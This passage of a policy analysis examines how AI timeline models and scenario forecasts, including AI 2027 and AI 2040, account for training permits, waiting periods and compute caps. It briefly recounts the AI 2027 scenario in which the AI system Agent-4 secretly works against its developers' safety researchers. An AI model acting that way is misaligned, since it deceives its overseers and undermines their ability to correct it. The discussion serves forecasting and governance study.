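0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10

This gives 2 to 10 percent for the United States. None of the markets covers a permit in the EU or the UK, so the only figures for them are the earlier estimates of 1 and 2 percent. Adding those gives about 5 to 13 percent for at least one of the three. The US figure already includes the chance of a major AI accident, because people who forecast safety rules have to consider one, so adding the full 2 points for accidents would count some of that risk twice.

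The share is the weakest part of this calculation. Manifold's prices imply that it is about half (44 ÷ 82), which would put the US chance near 20 percent even with the Metaculus figure for safety checks. That is hard to believe because none of the main bills in Congress contains a permit requirement. The range is only a partial check on the earlier estimates, since the shares used here come from those estimates and not from traders.

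## How compute-based timeline models treat regulation

The best-known models of when very capable AI will arrive have no input for regulation. They project how fast developers' computing power and methods will improve, so their dates apply only if no law slows that improvement. The AI Futures Project states this condition in its latest forecast. It expects AI to fully automate AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The group also simulates specific rules and finds delays of a few days to a year. None of those rules is a training permit, and the one most like a permit causes the shortest delay.

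### From computing power to a date

These models rest on one multiplication:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute here means the number of operations used in the largest training run, and algorithmic efficiency measures how much a developer gets out of each operation. If a new method halves the operations needed to reach the same level of skill, efficiency doubles. The forecaster projects both quantities, estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires, and finds the year when projected effective compute reaches that amount.

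Suppose a milestone requires 100 times the effective compute of today's largest run. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and the milestone arrives after:

ln 100 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 1.9 years

A law that froze training compute at today's level would leave only the growth in efficiency:

ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

The freeze would add about 2.3 years. A permit would usually do much less, because it makes runs start later without stopping them from growing. If every run started three months late but developers kept improving their methods in the meantime, training compute would lag by three months and efficiency would not lag at all. The date would move by:

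3 months × (ln 4 ÷ ln 12) ≈ 1.7 months

The fraction in brackets is the share of progress that comes from larger runs. If the law required developers to keep to the methods described in their applications, they would lose the full three months. The growth rates are illustrative, and the calculation ignores the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which most newer models include.

### Four models and the place for a permit

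Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set the pattern for these models in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, is AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train it by comparison with biology. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a person has used roughly 10^24 by the age of 30, which gives a low estimate. Counting the operations of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history gives a very high one, about 10^41. Cotra put most of the weight on figures in between, based on how much training a neural network comparable to the brain might need.

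The report then projected chip prices, algorithmic efficiency and the amount a developer would spend on one run. Spending would reach $1 billion by 2025 and double every two years until it hit 1 percent of US GDP. The median date when somebody could afford the run was about 2050. The model has no variable for whether a government would allow the run. A permit requirement would affect the forecast through spending, since a developer without approval cannot spend its budget on a covered run.

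Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), often called the full takeoff model, added a feedback loop, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes. As AI takes over more research tasks, AI research speeds up, efficiency rises and the next model arrives sooner. Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them. With Davidson's own settings, the model's forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2040.

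The model has no parameter for regulation either. A permit requirement would enter it through the size of the largest training run. Delaying a run would also delay the resulting AI system, so AI would start speeding up research later. The delay could therefore grow, unlike in Cotra's model.

GATE, which the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, connects the same kind of calculation to a model of the whole economy, in which investment in chips and research depends on expected gains from automation. With median settings, it gives 2034. Users could represent a permit only as a limit on training compute or as an extra cost of investment, and they would have to choose the size of the effect themselves.

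The AI Futures Model, from December 2025, drops the comparison with the brain. It starts from measurements by METR, a group that tests AI models, of how long a coding task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The AI Futures Project extrapolates this trend to three main milestones:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** AI fully automates an AI company's coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** AI fully automates AI research, including the choice of which experiments to run.
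- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The AI Futures Project allows for slower growth in computing power. Its list of constraints includes chip production, investment, recruitment and energy, but not laws. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, moved his personal median for AC from the model's output of late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data rather than regulation.

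| Model | Basis of the requirement | Median or central date | Where a permit would enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Computation in brains and evolution | About 2050 | Spending on the largest run |
| Full takeoff model (2023) | The same, with AI speeding up research | 2040 | Size of the largest run |
| GATE (2025) | The same, with a model of the economy | 2034 | Investment in training compute |
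| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Length of coding tasks | Late 2030 for AC, with Lifland's settings | Projected compute of the leading company |

The dates in the table are for different milestones, so they don't show a single forecast moving closer. But the older models' forecasts are also out of date. The AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s once it includes the growth in compute and efficiency since 2023. Updating those two inputs moved the date by about a decade. No plausible permit law would have moved it as far, so leaving out regulation was a small error compared with the models' other errors.

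Forecasting without new laws was also reasonable for the purpose, because a government deciding whether to act needs to know what it faces if it does nothing.

### A model with its own factor for regulation

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders accounted for regulation in *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely* (2023). They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at roughly human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

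| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Cut the running cost below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Invent and scale up cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Massively expand chip and power production | 46% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% |
| Avoid a delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% |
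| Avoid derailment by severe depression | 95% |

Multiplying all ten gives:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

The product is 0.4 percent with the factor for regulation and about 0.6 percent without it (0.004 ÷ 0.70). A 30 percent chance of derailment by regulation therefore lowers the estimate by less than 0.2 percentage points, because the technical steps already make it very small.

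The regulation factor would matter far more to someone who thought the technical steps were certain. The five derailment factors multiply to 38 percent, and removing the one for regulation raises that by 16 points, to 54 percent. After three more years of progress, the factors for algorithms and learning look much too low, so a version with current estimates would be more sensitive to regulation than the original.

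Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deserve credit for stating their assumption about regulation explicitly. Anyone who disagrees with the 70 percent can replace it, which is impossible in a model that leaves regulation out. But multiplying a long list of factors can produce a badly wrong estimate, even when each factor looks sensible.

One danger is that the steps depend on each other. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one where AI is easy to build and one where it is hard. Two steps each have a 90 percent chance of success in the easy world and 10 percent in the hard one. Each step has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying those gives 25 percent. The true chance that both succeed is higher:

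0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps, which is correct in principle but hard to do in one's head. To estimate the regulation factor properly, they had to imagine how governments would behave in a world that already had cheap, fast-learning AI and good robots. Those governments might regulate much more strictly than today's, since their voters would have more to fear, but they might also have less time to do so.

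Time is a problem for the factor in another way. A 70 percent chance of avoiding derailment over the 20 years to 2043 works out at a risk of about 1.8 percent a year, if the risk is constant. Over four years, the chance of avoiding derailment would be:

0.70^(4/20) ≈ 0.93

A forecaster who expects the milestone in 2027 can't use the 70 percent figure, because it covers 20 years and most of them would come after the milestone. The factor should start close to 1 and fall as the forecast date gets later.

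The model also assumes that regulation either derails AI or has no effect. A permit requirement would more often delay it. A one-year delay would change whether the AI arrives by the deadline only if it would otherwise have arrived in the final year. The 30 percent also covers every kind of law, including outright bans, so it can't serve as an estimate for permits.

### The forecast for 2027 and its condition

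The AI Futures Project moved its forecast sharply earlier on 10 November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) attributes the change mainly to a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range: 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

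Even the most aggressive version of the group's own model, from less than three months earlier, had assigned a probability of less than 4 percent to a speedup that large by November. The group therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure and compared the result with several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
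| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speedup gained per point of measured capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The February date moves later if the simulations must also match a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026, because the growth since then looks less steep. All the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

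This forecast is therefore conditional. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) uses a similar condition, suggesting a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence "without any slowdown interventions". Both forecasts come from people who want a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Jurkovic urges campaigners to seek a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months.

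For permits, the condition has very little effect on this forecast. A permit law would have to pass and take effect within about a year to affect a run that leads to SAR in 2027, and none of the governments considered here is close to passing one. Jurkovic seems to have a similar view of Washington, putting California and the companies first and recommending federal lobbying only if there is an incident roughly ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

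The omission matters more for anyone who thinks the forecast is too early. If SAR takes until the 2030s, a new president, a new Congress and several more incidents could come first. Regulation therefore mostly affects the later part of the distribution, and readers can learn little about that part from a median in 2027.

### What happens when the model includes a rule

By the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project had begun adding specific rules to its model, which lets it compare AI progress with and without a rule. Lifland published results on 1 December for three of the measures in Amodei's second essay. Other forecasters have done similar work.

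| Measure | Main assumptions | Median or estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every improved model | SAR by about 2 months, TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Continues throughout the period of rapid progress | SAR by about 2 weeks, TED-AI by about 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | Dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days |
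| 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities research | Starts in January 2027 | Intelligence explosion by about a year |

Lifland calls the assumptions about the 60 to 90 day period generous because they require Congress to act almost at once and don't let companies exempt small upgrades. A real law would probably start later and have gaps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on what such a rule could achieve. Lifland also stresses that the medians come from wide distributions.

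Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate delays to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a more distant milestone. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. These results agree well with Lifland's figures, but they aren't independent evidence, since an error in the model would affect both.

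A 60-day wait causes a delay of four months because it applies again to each new model. The delay isn't much longer because the company keeps working during each wait, using its previous model. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research. In 60 days with the old model, the company does as much as it would in 30 days with the new one, so each wait delays it by 30 days. Over four generations of models, the delay would be 120 days.

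The same reasoning explains why a short wait achieves so little. Häggström, who called Anthropic's 14-day wait inadequate, assumed for the sake of argument that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. If all research stopped during each wait, the six waits would delay that level by 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half of that because research continues during the waits.

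The six-week delay has an even smaller effect because it happens once, to one run. Anthropic's other research continues, and the chips that would have done the pretraining can run experiments. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. Even if the true figure were twice as high, Anthropic would lose less than a week of progress from a six-week wait.

Limits on research compute have a much larger effect because they apply to nearly everything a company does to improve its models. Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* in which a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and uses most of the freed compute to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap would gain a year, and think that even this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

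In August the AI Futures Project had simulated a stricter version that starts once AI fully automates coding. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. That leaves 5 percent for capabilities, but the simulation assumes that the safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5 percent would. The group also simulated its proposed rule that models must be at least nine months old before they are used in AI research. Compared with the compute limits, that rule allows faster progress at first and slower progress later, when the group thinks the danger is greatest.

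### Why none of these rules is a permit

Neither a waiting period nor a cap on research compute requires a developer to seek approval before a training run, and Anthropic's pretraining delay was voluntary.

That delay is still the best guide to a permit's effect, because both postpone the start of a large run while leaving other research alone. In the simulation, a delay of 42 days moved dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, which is 5 to 7 percent of the wait. If the same share applied to a permit that took six months, the delay would be:

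180 days × 0.05 to 0.07 ≈ 9 to 13 days

This is probably too low for a real permit system. A developer can lose little in a six-week delay by improving an existing model, but after six months it may have used up the easy improvements. The simulated delay also affected only one run, whereas a permit would apply to several runs in a row and to every major developer. Competitors can overtake a company that waits alone, but under a permit law they would have to wait too.

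This delay of 9 to 13 days is much smaller than the one in the illustration at the start of this section, where the date moved by more than half of the waiting time. In the illustration, every run was late and larger runs produced more than half of all progress. But in most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, most of the progress towards very capable AI comes from better software. Someone who thinks larger runs matter more than they do in these simulations should expect a permit to cause a longer delay.

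The effect of a permit depends heavily on whether researchers can keep finding better methods without large runs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would still have allowed about half of them. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow this kind of progress dramatically. A permit would restrict experiments much less than those caps, since almost all experiments would be far below its threshold.

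But the other half may be more valuable. Barnett found that the compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubles every year. Some methods also help much more in large runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a method might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If developers had to wait for permission to do large runs, they would discover and benefit from such methods later. A permit requirement would then slow efficiency gains as well as growth in training compute, and none of the simple calculations above allows for the slower efficiency gains.

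A useful simulation of a permit system would need to specify how long approval takes, how many runs need it, how often the authority refuses, and whether a developer can change its plans after applying. These details would come from the text of a law that has not been written.

### Kaplan's figures and the 10^26 line

All of this assumes that the runs that matter would need a permit. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, stated this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A permit requirement with the usual American threshold of 10^26 operations would not have applied to most of that year's releases from one of the leading developers.

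Counting the later stages of training as well as pretraining would not have brought these models under the law. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the essay, the user backslashN points to a clarification that the figure includes those later stages and quotes Kaplan's statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

Kaplan's statement covers only most models. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, argues that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute without contradicting it. Nesov guesses about 3 × 10^26 for an early version of Fable and 1.5 × 10^27 for the run that Anthropic has postponed to January. If those guesses are right, the permit requirement would have applied to Anthropic's most capable models and will apply to its next large one.

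The line would not hold for long, though. Nesov also guesses that methods developed in 2026 have made training about three times as efficient. A developer could then match that early version of Fable with:

3 × 10^26 ÷ 3 = 10^26 operations

That is right at the threshold, and another small improvement would put the run below it. A developer that didn't want to apply for a permit could wait for its methods to improve, then train a similar model without one. It would be behind competitors with permits for larger runs, but by a limited amount.

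A permit requirement at 10^26 would therefore limit only the physical compute in a timeline model, and only above that threshold. Efficiency gains can keep raising the effective compute of runs below it. The models would overstate a permit's effect if they assumed that every frontier run needed approval. Their starting compute figures may also be wrong, because Kaplan says that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high.

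The same problem affects forecasts of how many permits an authority would process. Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of other companies' models too, the authority would receive fewer applications and could decide them faster, but it would also examine a smaller share of the models that might be dangerous.

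A lower threshold would cover more runs, but at 10^25 the law would also apply to many start-ups. Licensing companies would probably work better than requiring a permit for each run. If one run above 10^26 brought a developer under the law, the licence could also cover its smaller runs. Anthropic would then have needed approval for its activities in general, including the models that were below the threshold according to Kaplan's figure.

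backslashN calls the figures "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a group with a smaller, hidden cluster might train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. That is a fair answer only while the most capable models still need more than 10^26 operations.

Lawmakers could use a different trigger. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which researchers often express as perplexity. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. In response, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and noted that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A permit law could in principle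 require approval for any run that a developer expects to fall below that level, whatever its size, so developers could no longer avoid the rule by using better training methods.

However, as Kaplan points out, loss does not capture what a model learns in the later stages of training. It is also hard to compare between companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game the measure, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text worse than it could. They think a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways of pacing AI. If permits depended on loss, the authority would have only the developer's own prediction of it before the run started, which is harder to check than a planned number of operations.

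## How scenario forecasts treat regulation

A scenario forecast tells the future as a story, so a new rule either appears in the plot or doesn't. In the best-known one, *AI 2027*, a committee vote delays superintelligence by about four months, and Congress never passes a permit law. A later scenario by the same group, *AI 2040*, describes an international deal that would control nearly all large training runs. But it presents the deal as a recommendation, and in August 2026 one author put the deal's chance at 18 percent.

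A timeline model simulates many futures and reports how often a milestone arrives by each date. A scenario follows only one. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, explain that they wrote theirs by repeatedly asking "what would happen next". This method can hide events that are likely overall but unlikely at any given moment. Suppose a permit law had a 10 percent chance of passing in each of five years. In every single year the likeliest outcome would be no law, so the story would never include one. Yet the chance of a law at some point would be:

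1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

The absence of a permit law from a scenario is therefore weak evidence that its authors consider one unlikely.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and splits into two endings in October 2027. By then OpenBrain has built Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

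The researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that China's leading developer is only two months behind. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain later shuts Agent-4 down and trains a model that is easier to understand but less capable. The new model speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending.

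Neither the committee nor its vote would pass the enactment test, because the committee's authority comes from a contract with one company and no law forbids OpenBrain from training without the committee's consent. The only relevant statute that Congress passes in the slowdown ending gives money to workers who lose their jobs.

A month after the vote, the president does use legal force. He invokes the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading American competitors and have most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. For the five companies, this is close to a moratorium. The legal objections described earlier make the Act a doubtful basis for stopping AI development, but in *AI 2027* the companies agree to support the plan in return for concessions, so the courts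 never have to decide. This is a large assumption, because a single company that refused could bring the case to court.

American and Chinese diplomats also discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. They act on none of these, mainly because neither government trusts the other or wants to be seen giving in. By February 2028 the president has chosen to race again.

The slowdown also depends on OpenBrain's lead. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives the company two strong American competitors, each only a month behind, and departs from the decision to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain would then have much more to lose by stopping, and a committee that controlled only OpenBrain could not slow the other two.

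### The deal in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, starts from a world where superintelligence would arrive in 2030 and describes how governments could delay it until 2040. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, which changes little. AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates debate five plans. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, explained them to Lawfare:

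| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as possible | No |
| C | Slows by a few months for safety, but keeps its lead | No |
| B | Slows down and holds China back, with methods from strict export controls to military strikes | No |
| A | Scales up slowly, with each side checking the other | Yes |
| S | Shuts AI development down | Yes |

A purely American permit law would fit best under Plan C, because approvals that took a few months would use up part of the lead over China. Plan A, which the authors recommend, is far stricter. It would work roughly like this:

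1. Countries declare their computing power and pause all new training runs while they negotiate, according to a summary by hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*.
2. Training resumes in special data centres, with inspectors from the United States, China and other countries. The centres publish their research activity, including how developers train each model, but keep the model weights secret.
3. Other data centres serve customers in private. Slow connections between their chips make them very inefficient for training.
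4. Chip makers sell only to licensed customers, and auditors track about 98.5 percent of AI chips, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes.
5. The new data centres have kill switches that both the United States and China can use if the deal collapses.

The deal includes kill switches because it would let the world's stock of chips grow. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it nine or ten times as fast. If the deal broke down after such an increase, the race would restart at a much higher speed.

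The same guess shows how much the untracked chips could matter. If one group secretly controlled the missing 1.5 percent, its research speed, compared with a project using every chip, would be:

3^(log₁₀ 0.015) ≈ 0.13

In ten years that group could do more than a year's worth of full-speed research. In practice the missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners, which would slow each of them much further, but the calculation still suggests that tracking 98.5 percent of chips is less reassuring than it sounds.

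Whether Plan A includes a training permit depends on how each country writes the deal into law. The opening pause is a moratorium. After it ends, an American law banning large training runs outside approved data centres would meet the enactment test, because nobody could lawfully start a run without official approval of the site. The law would have to pass in 2029, because the deal comes after the election.

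The plan is less clear about who would refuse a dangerous run. Kokotajlo distrusts a system that relies on one regulator, because its few staff might lack expertise or come under a company's influence. He wants outside scientists to judge the published research. That would help people spot a danger, but someone would still need the power to stop the run. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no actual decision procedures. This would be a serious gap in a permit system, which has to decide whether each run can go ahead.

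Critics also doubt that the plan is politically feasible. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts decide property claims. The plan has an alarmed president acting quickly in all of these areas. Friedman's objection is strong, because few of the bills in Congress go beyond testing and audits. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the aim of the plan's transparency rules but says they would be very hard to achieve.

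Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the order of events in the scenario, where almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He told Lawfare that he may regret this, because strong domestic rules would probably be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. Rodriguez and Cox report that in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he suggested limits on how companies divide their computing power, with 80 percent for serving customers and 20 percent for research and development. Like the compute caps discussed earlier, such a limit would not be a permit.

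### How likely the authors consider their own plan

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", but considers it plausible enough to aim for. Kokotajlo said in Axios' *First look* that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that is "probably not going to listen".

He has also put numbers on the plans. In the Lawfare interview, recorded on 3 August 2026, the host read out how his estimates had changed after the Hugging Face incident:

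| Plan | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 15% | 18% |
| Plan D | 30% | 20% |

Plan D lost 10 points and Plan A gained only 3. If the estimates cover every possibility, the other 7 points went to Plans B, C and S or to something outside the list. So the incident mainly made Kokotajlo expect some slowdown, and made him only slightly more confident of a deal with China.

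Even 18 percent is high compared with the estimates for permits in earlier sections. If half of the futures with a Plan A deal included an American permit law before 2030, the chance of such a law would be at least 9 percent, more than double the 4 percent estimated for Congress. Part of the difference is that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence by about 2028, and governments that expect it within months might do things that today's Congress would not consider. Someone who expects slower progress has less reason to accept his figure. The figure also has no stated deadline, so it may include deals made after 2029.

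### Sets of scenarios without probabilities

Other groups have written several scenarios at once, so that no single story looks like the forecast. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five, each with two endings. Its two main variables are whether AI research automates itself quickly or progress is gradual, and whether one developer dominates or many compete. The scenarios range from a plateau in AI progress, through corporate dominance and geopolitical rivalry, to a rapid take-off. Regulation enters them as a reaction to events rather than as a main variable.

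In one ending of the plateau scenario, a company releases a capable model that anyone can download. A research collective removes its safeguards, and hackers use the uncensored versions in a wave of cyberattacks. In 2028 the United States, the EU and China pass matching laws that ban the open publication of models trained with more than the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies can still train such models without approval, because the laws only restrict publication. In another scenario, deepfakes push the United States towards restricting open models, which strengthens a few large companies, an effect critics also fear from permits.

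Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, start from what governments do. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and describe four responses to advanced AI:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them.
- **US National Project:** the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide.
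- **Light-Touch:** private companies continue with little interference, much as in 2025.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage rival projects.

They then rate the risks of each response:

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
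| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means harmful conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent. In their ratings, Barnett and Scher judge how dangerous each response would be, not how likely it is. They favour a halt, which might have to last decades, and admit it would be difficult to achieve.

A national permit law doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. It would be stricter than the light-touch approach, but it would leave companies in charge of development and wouldn't bind other countries. It could still become part of an off switch, because an agency that approves training runs would already know who is planning them and where. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the off switch before they agree to use it, which is probably the best argument for a permit law that rejects few applications at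 first.

### A workshop that put numbers on policies

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop that tried to combine scenarios with probabilities. About 20 people took part, including professional forecasters and experts on AI and policy. Aldred (2023) published the results in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* on 16 May, the day Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

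The organisers first wrote four scenarios for 2030. In one, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians, and the United States leads the world towards a treaty banning training runs above about 10^28 operations. In another, an international body controls the only superintelligent system and an agency prevents rivals. Of the other two, one ends with a shrinking human population and one with human extinction. Participants then identified events that would make each scenario more likely, and forecast those events separately.

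| Event | Deadline | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Required reporting of large training runs | 2026 | 15% |
| Restrictions on computing capacity | 2027 | 15% |
| Limits on access to AI models through software interfaces | 2027 | 7% |
| Compulsory firmware that tracks how chips are used | 2028 | 7% |
| US–China treaty on transparency about large training runs | 2030 | 16% |

The workshop also considered licences for large data centre clusters, but its report gives no probability for them. Participants gave a 16 percent chance to a treaty that would only make large training runs visible to both sides. That visibility is a small part of what Plan A would require.

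Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned against treating the figures as authoritative. The 15 percent forecast for required reporting soon looked too low. If President Biden's reporting order of October 2023 counts, that forecast gets a Brier score of (0.15 − 1)² ≈ 0.72, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. The forecast for restrictions on computing capacity has done better, since the United States still had none in December 2026. Two outcomes are too few to judge the group's accuracy, but the order shows that a president can impose a weak rule within months.

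The participants also estimated how much a disaster would matter. They gave US limits on the compute used in training runs a 30 percent chance by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and 10 percent if it didn't. A forecaster who put the chance of such a catastrophe at 25 percent could combine the two:

0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.15

However, the workshop defined a moderate catastrophe very loosely, as any disaster that led a senior official of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia or China to express concern publicly. Participants gave this an 80 percent chance by 2030. A disaster that only just met the definition would probably raise the chance of a permit law much less than one that killed dozens of people.

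### What scenarios add, and how readers misuse them

Scenarios are most useful for working out what might come before a strict rule. The triggers in these stories are a leaked memo, a presidential election, a wave of cyberattacks and a blackmail campaign, and governments in them rarely act through ordinary legislation. In *AI 2027*, a president, a few executives and a committee make the important decisions, while Congress mostly investigates. If that is realistic, the enactment test will leave out much of what governments do to slow AI, and a low probability of a permit law is not good evidence that development will continue at full speed.

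Public concern about AI would also have to rise considerably to match these scenarios. When the memo leaks in *AI 2027*, 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. In the survey of voters from May and June 2026, only 6 percent named it among their top two issues.

Readers of scenario forecasts often mistake a vivid outcome for a likely one. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, based on what seemed most plausible, and added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome. Having two endings doesn't make each of them 50 percent likely, and the 6–4 vote in the story doesn't mean there is a 60 percent chance of a slowdown.

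Detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* makes this point about plans that need many conditions to hold at once. The slowdown ending needs at least five things to happen: a leak, a committee with real power, a vote to slow down, rivals who give up their chips, and a successful repair of the AI's goals. If each had a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have:

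0.70^5 ≈ 0.17

Readers can also mistake a recommendation for a forecast. *AI 2040* is named for the date its authors hope governments will achieve with a deal. Their date without a deal is 2030, which is the median estimate of project lead Thomas Larsen and later than Kokotajlo expects. Quoting 2040 as the group's prediction would add a decade to its timeline by assuming the success of a plan that Kokotajlo thinks will probably not happen.

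A scenario that predicts technology well may still predict politics badly. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, credits the scenario with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026. In the scenario, though, the government doesn't get a seat in OpenBrain's management until October 2027. The real Department of Commerce forced two of Anthropic's models out of public use in June 2026, 16 months earlier, under an administration that opposed regulating AI.

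## From a chance of enactment to a change in the forecast

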